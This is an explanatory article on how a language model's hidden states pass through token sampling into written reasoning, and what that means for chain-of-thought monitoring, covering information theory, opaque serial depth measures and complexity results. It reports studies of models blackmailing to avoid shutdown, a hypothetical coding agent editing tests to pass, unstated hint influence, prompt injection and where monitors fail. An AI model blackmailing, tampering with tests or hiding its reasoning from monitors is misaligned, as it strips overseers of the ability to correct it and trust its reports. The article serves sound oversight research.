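# What the discrete sampling bottleneck means for monitoring a model's reasoning

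## How a language model's hidden states become written reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list called the vocabulary. To pick each token, the network computes with vectors (ordered lists of numbers, often thousands long), then reduces the result to one token drawn from the vocabulary. This reduction is the sampling bottleneck. Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, and AI companies and government institutes now read that reasoning for signs of error or bad intent. How much they can learn from it depends on what information passes through the bottleneck from the vectors to the tokens.

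### One step of generation

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as a stack of layers working on one vector per token. For example, gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters anyone can download, has 36 layers, vectors of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It is no longer near the frontier, but the basic machinery is the same.

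The step begins with a table lookup. Every vocabulary entry has its own row of learned numbers, its embedding, and the model copies out the row for the latest token. That row is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as a sum:

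$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

The value of the stream at a given layer, $h_\ell$, is a hidden state. One run through all the layers is a forward pass.

Each layer begins with attention, which brings in information from other positions. The layer multiplies the hidden state at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query vector. It computes a key vector and a value vector in the same way from the hidden state at each position up to and including the current one. It then scores the query against each key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026) point out in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* that attention is the only operation in the network that mixes positions. The feed-forward block comes next and works on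 each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by the output matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, so 201,088 of them in gpt-oss-120b. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

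$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Take a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1:

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 2 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| but | 1 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| wait | 0 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| stop | −1 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% |

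A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. The program that runs the model then makes a random draw. At T = 1, it might generate a number between 0 and 1 and choose "so" for anything below 0.644, "but" for anything from 0.644 to 0.881, and so on down the column. If the number is 0.70, the program appends "but" to the text and looks up its embedding, and the next forward pass starts from that embedding.

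It is the same row whether "but" had a probability of 24% or 99%. Nothing in it records that "so" was the favourite, or what in the 2,880 numbers of the final hidden state made "but" a candidate at all. A single choice from the vocabulary can carry only a small number of bits, and in an ordinary transformer that choice is the only thing the next pass receives as new input. (Some experimental models feed back a whole vector in its place.)

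### What the cache keeps

Some of the model's internal state remains available after each token is drawn. The next pass needs keys and values from every earlier position, so the program stores them, layer by layer, in the key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) defines each key and each value as a linear projection of the hidden state at that layer and position, so the entries are roughly compressed copies of the hidden states. Going by the sizes in OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-120b stores 512 numbers for the keys and 512 for the values at each of its 36 layers, or 36,864 numbers for every token of text. Half of the layers can use entries from only the last 128 tokens, and the other half can use entries from the whole text so far.

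After the model writes "but", later passes can still use much of the computation that led to it, including whatever favoured "so". However, attention at layer 10 uses keys and values that layer 10 computed at earlier positions, and it cannot send them to layer 3. Cached information can move to later positions and higher layers but not to lower ones, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens.

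The final hidden state, which produces the logits, does not enter the cache. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that each layer's attention reads the output of the layer below. No layer sits above the last one to read its output, so whatever the last layer adds can affect the rest of the text only through the token that the program samples.

The model's parameters and the tokens so far determine the contents of the cache. Anyone who has both could delete the cache, run the text through the model again and recover the same vectors, apart from rounding error. In principle, then, the full text determines a given model's hidden states, but a person who has only the text cannot work them out, because that takes 36 layers of arithmetic on each token.

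### Written reasoning

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. The journalist Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to written working on a hard maths problem, because the model can do only so much in a single pass, so it writes an intermediate result and continues from there. In the loop just described, the model writes "the remainder is 7", and the next pass takes that as input at the bottom layer.

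In early examples of written reasoning, a user asked an ordinary model to think step by step, and it did better. Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before they answer, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b three levels of reasoning effort, with longer chains of thought at higher levels. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model scored 50.4% at the lowest level and 92.5% at the highest, without tools. The smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, gpt-oss-120b improved far less, from 85.9% to 90.0%. Longer reasoning seems to help most on problems that require working something out.

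The gpt-oss format puts the chain of thought and the text meant for users in separate channels. This separation matters for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, argues that the two kinds of text are under different pressures. Training rewards the final output for looking good. If training leaves the chain of thought ungraded, and shapes it only through its usefulness in reaching a rewarded answer, the chain may contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to cheat. Some developers may want to grade the reasoning for brevity or style, but the paper warns that this could make it a less accurate account of how the model decides.

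### What a monitor can look at

A monitor is a person or model that examines another model's text, actions or activations (internal vectors, including hidden states) for signs of a specified behaviour. People cannot read 20,000 tokens for every problem, so machines do most of the monitoring. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), it is now common for one language model to review another's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

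Each kind of evidence has limits. If an AI agent with access to a bank account makes a payment, a monitor of its actions sees the payment, which may look ordinary. Korbak and colleagues cite a chain of thought that reads "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which lets a monitor of the text recognise a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. If the model had left that sentence out, only the activations would have remained to check. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input, to look for signs of a particular property. That requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack with commercial systems.

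The term "chain of thought" can mean different things. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the raw reasoning tokens from the summaries some providers release in their place, and from the explanation the user sees, in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A summary can omit hesitations and changes of course, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Someone monitoring the summary therefore faces a second bottleneck in addition to token sampling.

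### Monitorability and faithfulness

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adopts an earlier definition of monitorability as the degree to which overseers can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include whether people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Li and colleagues state explicitly that monitorability also depends on the monitor, since a strong reader may catch what a weak one misses. Monitorability is therefore best understood as how well a given monitor can use the evidence it has to identify a particular property of a model's behaviour.

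Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning describes the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard for it, requiring that the hidden states encode the content of the written step and that this encoding help cause the output.

Written reasoning can be unfaithful and still be useful to a monitor. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that fails a test. It writes that the fault lies in an outside library it cannot change, so it will edit the test to make the program pass. However, nothing in its hidden states related to the library, and it chose to edit the test because that was the quickest way to get a pass. The text is unfaithful because the stated reason is false, but it still contains the plan to tamper with the test, so a monitor that reads it can step in before the edit happens.

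Experiments find a similar but less clear separation between faithfulness and monitorability. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to write shorter chains of thought. They measured faithfulness indirectly, by how much a model's reasoning on one question helped other models predict its answer to a similar one. This measure fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. On a diabetes prediction task, for example, one trained model still named blood glucose as the main risk factor, although its answers no longer reliably followed glucose. To test monitorability, they tried to sway the models' answers, in some medical questions by adding "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", and checked whether a monitor that read only the reasoning could tell when a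 model had been swayed. It mostly still could, except when the reasoning had been shortened very heavily. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. Much of the fall in faithfulness arose because the trained models answered less consistently from one attempt to the next, so even an honest explanation would not have made their answers predictable.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left key factors out of their reasoning. The monitor can also be at fault. Li and colleagues had a panel of three OpenAI models judge another model's analyses of security flaws in code. Although the panel saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, it graded only 42% of the analyses correctly. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Two people who judged the analyses agreed with each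 other moderately well, and far better than the panel agreed with either of them. It seems that the panel failed to use evidence that was good enough for a careful reader.

An overseer can therefore tolerate gaps and a good deal of inaccuracy in a chain of thought, as long as the text doesn't omit anything the overseer would have acted on.

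## How much information one sampled token can carry

The usual argument that the sampling bottleneck discards most of a model's thinking is based on counting bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *AI 2027*, a scenario of near-future AI development (April 2025), assumes a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Picking one of them takes log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly the size of a single number in the 16-bit format common in training. The residual stream holds thousands of such numbers. With 4,096 of them, the total is 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison using 15 bits per token and a vector of 2,560 numbers, and finds a ratio of about 2,700.

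In the scenario, a fictional company closes the gap by passing the vector back to the early layers, and its researchers can no longer simply read the model's reasoning. The scenario calls this neuralese, an informal name for reasoning in long chains of hidden states that people cannot read. The scenario also argues that the number of layers limits how many steps a model can take between tokens. That argument is separate from the bit count and could be sound without it.

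### Capacity, entropy and mutual information

The arithmetic is correct, but both figures are capacities. A capacity is the number of bits a container could hold if every possible content were equally likely. For a chain of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$, it is $N \log_2 |V|$. How much a token carries in practice depends on how predictable it was, and the measure of that is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

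If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.05 each, the entropy is about 0.57 bits. For the four tokens in the earlier temperature table, it is 1.4 bits at T = 1, out of a possible 2. A token carries the full 16.6 bits only when all 100,000 candidates are equally likely, and the model would then be writing gibberish.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer AIME questions at a temperature of 1, and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. It was below 0.01 for 50.64% of them and above 0.672 for only 20%. Four in five tokens therefore carried less than one bit, whether the entropy was measured in bits or in the natural units more common in machine learning (0.672 natural units are 0.97 bits). The predictable tokens were often word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions.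 The less predictable ones included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", words at which the reasoning can change direction.

These figures imply that a sampled token carries even less information than *AI 2027* states. They also imply that the model leaves most of each token's capacity unused, which would be odd if it were short of capacity.

Entropy is still not the same as information about the model's reasoning. Raise the temperature in the earlier table from 0.5 to 2, and the entropy goes from 0.7 to 1.8 bits. The extra bit comes from the random draw and tells a reader nothing about the hidden state. An overseer needs mutual information, the amount by which the chain of thought $C$ reduces uncertainty about some fact $S$:

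$$I(S;C) = H(S) - H(S \mid C)$$

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, put the three quantities in order:

$$I(R;C \mid x) \le H(C \mid x) \le N \log_2 |V|$$

Here $x$ is the question and $R$ is the reasoning state behind a full solution. The bandwidth argument uses the last term, but the first is the one that matters for oversight.

A vector's nominal capacity can be just as misleading. Chen and colleagues put the upper limit for a vector of $d$ numbers at $d \times B$ bits, where $B$ is the number of bits per number that remain reliable despite noise and limited precision. They add that a vector may hold noise and spurious correlations as well as useful computation. The 65,536-bit figure comes from setting $B$ to 16.

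A vector's nominal capacity can be far higher than the amount of information it carries. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a model called CALM that predicts one vector for every four tokens and then decodes the vector into text. They first found that 10 numbers were enough to recover the four tokens with over 99.9% accuracy, but a slight error in the vector could produce unrelated text, and they could not train a language model on this code. The version that worked used 128 numbers and tolerated substantial noise. At 16 bits each, those numbers would hold 2,048 bits, while four tokens need at most 72, so most of the nominal capacity in this design was used to protect against error.

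Even at one reliable bit per number, the vector's 4,096 numbers would still hold about 250 times as much information as a token can. The bandwidth argument is right that a gap exists, but an overseer can't infer from its size whether the token leaves out anything important.

### What the random draw discards

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, describes two stages of information loss. The model first compresses the residual stream into a probability distribution over tokens, and sampling a single token then loses more information.

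In principle, the first stage can lose very little of the final vector. The output matrix of gpt-oss-120b produces about 70 times as many scores as the vector has numbers, so with exact arithmetic one could usually recover the rescaled vector from the complete list of probabilities. In practice, much of the detail needed to do this lies in tokens with tiny probabilities. A reader can't learn from the text whether "giraffe" had a chance of one in a billion or one in a trillion, because the difference doesn't affect anything the model is likely to write. Results that early layers computed and later layers overwrote may not reach the final vector at all.

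The second stage is easier to undo, because anyone who can run the model can sample again. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this systematically with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They generated one response to a question and went through it token by token. Wherever another token had a probability of at least 5%, they swapped it in and had the model write 30 new endings. They then used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to look for points where the odds among those answers changed abruptly.

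In one physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out at 8.9, the correct answer. It then gave the result as 9.8. The digit 9 had a probability of 54% at that point and the digit 8 had 29%, and the odds among the final answers, which had been fairly stable, collapsed there. In another question the abrupt change came at an opening bracket that introduced an inessential aside. The share of responses with at least one such change varied a lot by task:

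| Task | Responses with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% |
| Ending a short story | 7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |

If one sampled token can change the answer, the model may not have made a decision before that point, so the text may not be hiding one. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may in effect decide as each token is sampled. A single transcript is then a poor guide to what the model might do on another run, even if it leaves out nothing about this one.

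In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to newer reasoning models in a test scenario where models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. For each sentence in a chain of thought, they generated 100 continuations from that point and compared the outcomes. Replacing a sentence often failed to remove its idea, because the model expressed it again later. So they kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more effect. Someone who read only one transcript would probably have taken the survival statements as the motive.

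In a second experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. They selected 40 reasoning chains that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, pasted longer and longer openings of each chain into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 endings each time. The rate of hinted answers rose, usually gradually, as the opening got longer. The hint had affected the text throughout in small ways; for example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

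Resampling can therefore recover influences that no individual sentence reveals. But it takes a lot of compute, and Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens to analyse one response. It also recovers only the distribution over texts, so more samples will not uncover a fact inside the model that has no effect on the probabilities of anything it might write.

### Readers of text and readers of activations

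A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this limit precise. If a fact $S$ can affect the chain of thought $C$ only through the hidden states $h$, then

$$I(S;C) \le I(S;h)$$

Sampling can lose information about $S$, but neither sampling nor later analysis of the text can add information that the hidden states lacked. An ideal reader of activations can therefore infer $S$ at least as well as an ideal reader of text. In practice, activations sometimes reveal more. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers could recover the correct answer from a model's hidden states even though its chain of thought ended in a wrong one.

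The inequality is a limited guide to actual monitors because it compares readers who make perfect use of everything they see. A probe may read only a few vectors and use them poorly, while a language model that monitors text can read the whole chain and already understands English. The inequality also ignores how much computation a reader needs. The full text and the parameters determine the hidden states, so a reader who could rerun the model would lose nothing by starting from the text. That reader would know the probabilities before the draw, so the 0.57 bits in the example above would reflect only chance. The loss is a practical problem for people who lack the parameters, or who have them but cannot interpret the vectors.

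Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, divide a text monitor's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the monitor's failure to predict the model's behaviour from its reasoning. Elicitation error is the monitor's failure to judge that behaviour correctly, even when the behaviour is known. The researchers expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which have limited ability to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. If a model did learn a private code, a copy of the same model would have no information gap when monitoring it, so such a model may be its own best monitor.

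### When the fact of interest is one bit

The earlier coding agent could follow plan A and repair the program, or follow plan B and edit the test. If an overseer thinks the two equally likely, the uncertainty is exactly one bit. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies another two-way choice in real models, whether to call a tool, and tries to predict it from hidden states at different points, starting before the first reasoning token.

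A single token has room for sixteen such facts, and a chain of 20,000 tokens has room for hundreds of thousands. Capacity isn't the obstacle. The overseer's chances depend on how much the text differs between the two plans, as some made-up cases show:

| How the text depends on the plan | Mutual information | Accuracy of an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes "repair" under A and "edit" under B | 1 bit | 100% |
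| A sentence opens with "Wait" 10% of the time under A and 7% under B, and the reader sees one sentence | 0.002 bits | 51.5% |
| The same rates, and the reader sees 1,000 independent sentences | about 0.8 bits | about 96% |
| Every possible text is equally likely under A and B | 0 bits | 50% |

In the first case, one word is enough to tell the plans apart, and it uses a small part of the token's capacity. In the last case, the chain may have 20,000 tokens and thousands of bits of entropy and still not help tell the plans apart. The middle rows use the 30% difference that Macar and colleagues found for "Wait". The text in these rows does carry information about the plan, but a real monitor would need to know both rates in advance and have a lot of text to count.

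Anwar and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Reading the chain as well as the prompt can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y;C \mid x)}$$

where $Y$ is the property the monitor is looking for, $x$ is now the prompt, and the information is in natural units. In the second row of the table, the limit works out at about 5 percentage points, and the real gain is 1.5. If the mutual information is zero, so is the gain.

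They also consider whether a chain that the model needs for its task must be useful to a monitor. When the property depends only on the model's output $O$ and the prompt, the information in the chain splits into two parts:

$$I(O;C \mid x) = I(Y;C \mid x) + I(O;C \mid Y,x)$$

The first part is the information about the property, and the second is the information about everything else in the output. A chain could contain all the working that the agent needs to write its code, making the left-hand side large, while all of that information falls in the second part. If the agent needs the chain to produce its output, the text must contain some information about that output. Whether this includes the overseer's one bit depends on the model, and training can change it.

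Some facts take more than one bit to describe. A detailed scheme for sabotage might take several hundred, but a hundred tokens can carry up to 1,660 bits. Capacity seems more likely to limit what a model can do than what an overseer can learn, for example if the model has to carry many half-finished possibilities from one step to the next.

### Error correction and wider text

The bit count has met objections even as an argument about performance. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* records the reply that tokens may divide the vector space into the bins that matter, so that whatever the model discards is superfluous. Following the technologist Eric Drexler, the post argues against this reply on the grounds that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use rich vectors consisted of tokens for human speech sounds.

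It also mentions error correction, which is a stronger reason to expect discrete symbols to last. A vector that a model computes will usually be slightly off. If it is fed back directly as the next input, the next step starts with that error and may add its own, and the errors can build up over thousands of steps. Sampling a token removes small errors. Suppose the final hidden state is slightly wrong but "7" remains by far the most likely token. The program picks "7", and the next pass starts from exactly the same embedding as it would have without the error. A larger error may produce the wrong token, but that token stays in the text, where a later pass or a monitor can detect it. Sampling also introduces mistakes of its own, as the physics answer of 9.8 shows.

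CALM offers some support. When Shao and colleagues fed the predicted vectors back into the model, its performance fell noticeably, so they fed back the four decoded tokens instead. But they attribute the fall to the difficulty of unpacking such a compact vector, not to a build-up of errors.

Their design also shows that a wider channel can still use words. Enlarging the vocabulary is a poor way to widen the channel, because doubling the bits per token means squaring the number of entries, from 100,000 to 10 billion. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese*, a forum post, proposes that a small decoder turn each output vector into several tokens and an encoder turn those tokens into the next input. CALM does roughly this with four tokens at a time. *Cola2* (2026) describes a more flexible system in which each vector covers a span of text and the model predicts how many tokens the span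 needs. A separate network generates the vectors block by block, and the decoder then turns them into text. If later vectors draw directly on earlier ones, the words translate the process but are no longer a step in it, so a monitor loses much of the benefit of reading them.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a way to judge such designs. An output channel counts as natural language only if the model learned to produce natural language there in pre-training (its initial training on large amounts of text). The channel may contain only tokens whose meanings come from that training, and developers must not modify the model to treat them as another kind of data. Several ordinary tokens per pass could meet these conditions, but a new set of symbols that each stood for a phrase could not.

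It isn't clear that models would use the extra capacity. One commenter on the forum post reported simple tests in which chains of thought had rather low entropy compared with other model-written text. Another pointed out that chains of thought rely heavily on stock phrases and repetition, which one wouldn't expect from reinforcement learning if models were short of bandwidth. The measurements by Wang and colleagues also support this doubt. Four tokens per pass would give the coding agent four times as many places to mention plan B, but wouldn't make it any more likely to do so.

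## Why long reasoning has to pass through the written tokens

Counting steps gives an overseer some assurance that written reasoning contains something useful, while counting bits gives none. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest sequence of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. In one forward pass, an ordinary transformer can take only a few hundred large steps of this kind. If a problem requires more, the model has to write something down and continue from there.

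### The only route back to the first layer

Let $h_\ell(t)$ be the hidden state at layer ℓ and position $t$ in the text, with $h_0(t)$ for the embedding and $L$ for the number of layers. An ordinary transformer has two kinds of connection:

$$h_{\ell-1}(s) \rightarrow h_\ell(t) \quad \text{for } s \le t$$

$$h_L(t) \rightarrow \text{token} \rightarrow h_0(t+1)$$

The upper line covers everything inside the network, including the KV cache. Each step within the network moves up one layer, so a path reaches the top after $L$ steps, no matter how many positions it crosses. The lower line is sampling, the only connection that leads back down.

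Suppose a coding agent runs on a 94-layer model, and at token 100, layer 60 identifies a date conversion as the fault. The cache stores that result, so the model can still retrieve it at token 5,000, but only at layer 61 or above. That leaves at most 34 layers to build on it. If the next part of the reasoning needs 50 layers, waiting doesn't help. The model has to write a token that depends on the result, so that a new pass can start from that token at the first layer. Korbak and colleagues base much of their case for monitoring on this need to write.

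*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts the sequential operations in Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from 2025 with 94 layers. Each layer performs five large operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, with three in attention and two in the feed-forward block. One forward pass therefore takes 94 × 5 = 470 sequential operations. If the model writes 1,000 tokens and each depends on the one before, the longest path grows to 470,000 operations, but the longest stretch without a written token is still 470.

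The guarantee is weaker than these figures suggest. A plan that takes 5,000 operations in a row needs at least 11 passes, so the path must go through at least ten written tokens. Ten tokens can carry at most about 166 bits, and they may be scattered among 20,000 others. Much of the detail can stay in the cache. A long plan must therefore affect the text, but the path argument alone doesn't show that the text will describe the plan.

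### Measuring hidden depth

A count of layers is a poor measure once designs differ, because it isn't obvious what should count as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrow a measure from complexity theory. They picture the network as a circuit of simple gates. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of two, or apply a reasonably smooth function to one. The depth of a circuit is its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

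$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over circuits of reasonable size (at most polynomial in the number of parameters), and $P$ ranges over the paths in each circuit. Without the size limit, one could replace any network with a huge lookup table, which would have little depth however much reasoning the network did.

The researchers then mark some points in the computation as interpretable, such as the prompt and every sampled token. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one set of interpretable points and the next. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass over the longest text it can handle.

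Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but a safety claim needs only an upper bound on depth, and any circuit that works gives one. A circuit can sum $n$ numbers in about $\log_2 n$ rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. By the same method, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models they analysed and 11,662 for the largest. Each addition or multiplication is one step in these figures, so they aren't comparable with the 470 above, where a whole matrix multiplication is one step.

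They also derived how the bound grows for other designs. In the table, $D$ is the length of the vectors, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $K$ is the number of hidden reasoning steps. Constant factors are left out.

| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Layers that carry a hidden state from each token to the next | $(L + T)\log D$ |
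| Hidden vectors fed back as the next input | $L K(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | None in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

Longer text adds almost nothing to the hidden depth of an ordinary transformer's reasoning, but in the other designs that depth can grow with the length of the reasoning or without any such limit.

Redwood Research has turned this idea into a measure that a company could report before it trains a model. It allows any gate that turns two 32-bit values into one, and caps the circuit at $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer, the result is roughly

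$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17)$$

For a model with 94 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 94 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 7,708. Doubling the text adds only 94, while doubling the layers doubles the total. Among open models with a chain of thought, Redwood found none above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

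The measure also applies to whole systems. A team of agents that exchange written messages has the hidden depth of one forward pass, and so does an agent that condenses its notes into a written summary. If the agents exchanged hidden states instead, their hidden depths would add up.

Training improves a network by calculating how a small change in each internal number would affect the result. Sampling normally blocks this calculation at each token, which is another safeguard among Redwood's conditions for a readable channel (see the previous section). If developers found a way around this, training could adjust the tokens directly to suit the next pass, and the tokens might lose their ordinary meanings.

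Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, offered a simpler test in a forecasting question, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?* A system has text bottlenecks if every path of more than 100,000 large operations passes through a form that people can understand, such as tokens. A separate condition, "long thoughts", requires at least a million of these operations in total. Roger counts four per layer, which gives GPT-3 (2020) about 400 per forward pass. GPT-3 would meet the "long thoughts" condition after writing 10,000 tokens but not after 1,000.

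| | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Redwood Research | Roger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | A simple operation on one or two numbers | Any function of two 32-bit values | A matrix multiplication or similar |
| What counts as readable | A judgement, with two suggested tests | A channel that began as natural language and that developers haven't repurposed | Categories that people can understand |
| Result | A number | A number | Yes or no |

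The definitions can give different results for the same model. Suppose reinforcement learning gradually turns a chain of thought into gibberish. Redwood would still count every token as readable, because its measure depends on how developers built and trained the channel. One of the tests Brown-Cohen et al. suggest is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text. Gibberish would fail this test, so the hidden depth would span the whole chain. It would presumably also fail Roger's requirement that people can understand the text.

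A yes-or-no threshold can also miss large changes. *13 Arguments* lowers Roger's limit from 100,000 operations to 10,000. A 94-layer model that fed hidden vectors back for 20 passes would reach 9,400 operations, so it would still be under the lower limit even though it had 20 times the hidden depth of an ordinary model.

Greater depth doesn't necessarily make a model more capable, either. Redwood's measure gives the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro an unusually high value because some calculations take many sequential steps but very little computing, which Redwood considers a flaw in its definition. A model might also have depth that it never learned to use.

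### What complexity theory proves

Without written reasoning, a transformer can solve only problems in a complexity class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve when their depth is fixed, their size grows at most polynomially with the input length, and their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The class includes useful tasks that split well into parallel parts, such as multiplying long numbers and sorting lists.

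A transformer probably can't track five cups through a long series of swaps in a single forward pass. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the last one, and under a standard conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth can handle every length of series in one pass. A transformer can do so if it writes down the new arrangement after each swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much an ideal transformer gains from different amounts of writing. For an input of length $n$:

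| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log $n$ | At most what a computer can solve with a very small (logarithmic) memory |
| In proportion to $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A few written steps buy little. For an input of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is only about 20, and the researchers knew of no concrete reasoning problem for which a chain on that scale would help. The gain becomes large when the chain grows at least as fast as the input. Their general result compares chains of $t(n)$ steps with ordinary computer time:

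$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The left-hand side means that one written token can do the work of one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The right-hand side limits the gain: an ordinary program can reproduce the transformer's answer in roughly the square of the number of steps. (The tilde hides logarithmic factors.)

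*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) has since proved that chains of about $n^{1.01}$ steps can solve some problems that chains of about $n$ steps can't, and that the same holds for any such increase in the exponent. So there is no general length beyond which a longer chain stops helping.

These theorems support the path argument, but they don't establish when a particular model will need to write out its steps. They concern inputs that grow without limit, and a deep network may handle a list of ten swaps in one pass even though it would fail at ten thousand. The constructions use idealised attention and numerical precision that grows with the text. They show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

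The limit on unwritten reasoning seems to hold fairly well across different idealisations of the transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for models with fixed precision. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

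### Why filler tokens add width but not depth

A model might gain from writing even if the words meant nothing, because each extra token gives it another position at which to compute, and later positions can read the results from the cache. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this with a small transformer of four layers and 34 million parameters. The task, 3SUM, was to say whether any three items in a list of digit strings added up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The model failed on the harder versions when it had to answer at once, but got every one right with a row of dots before the answer.

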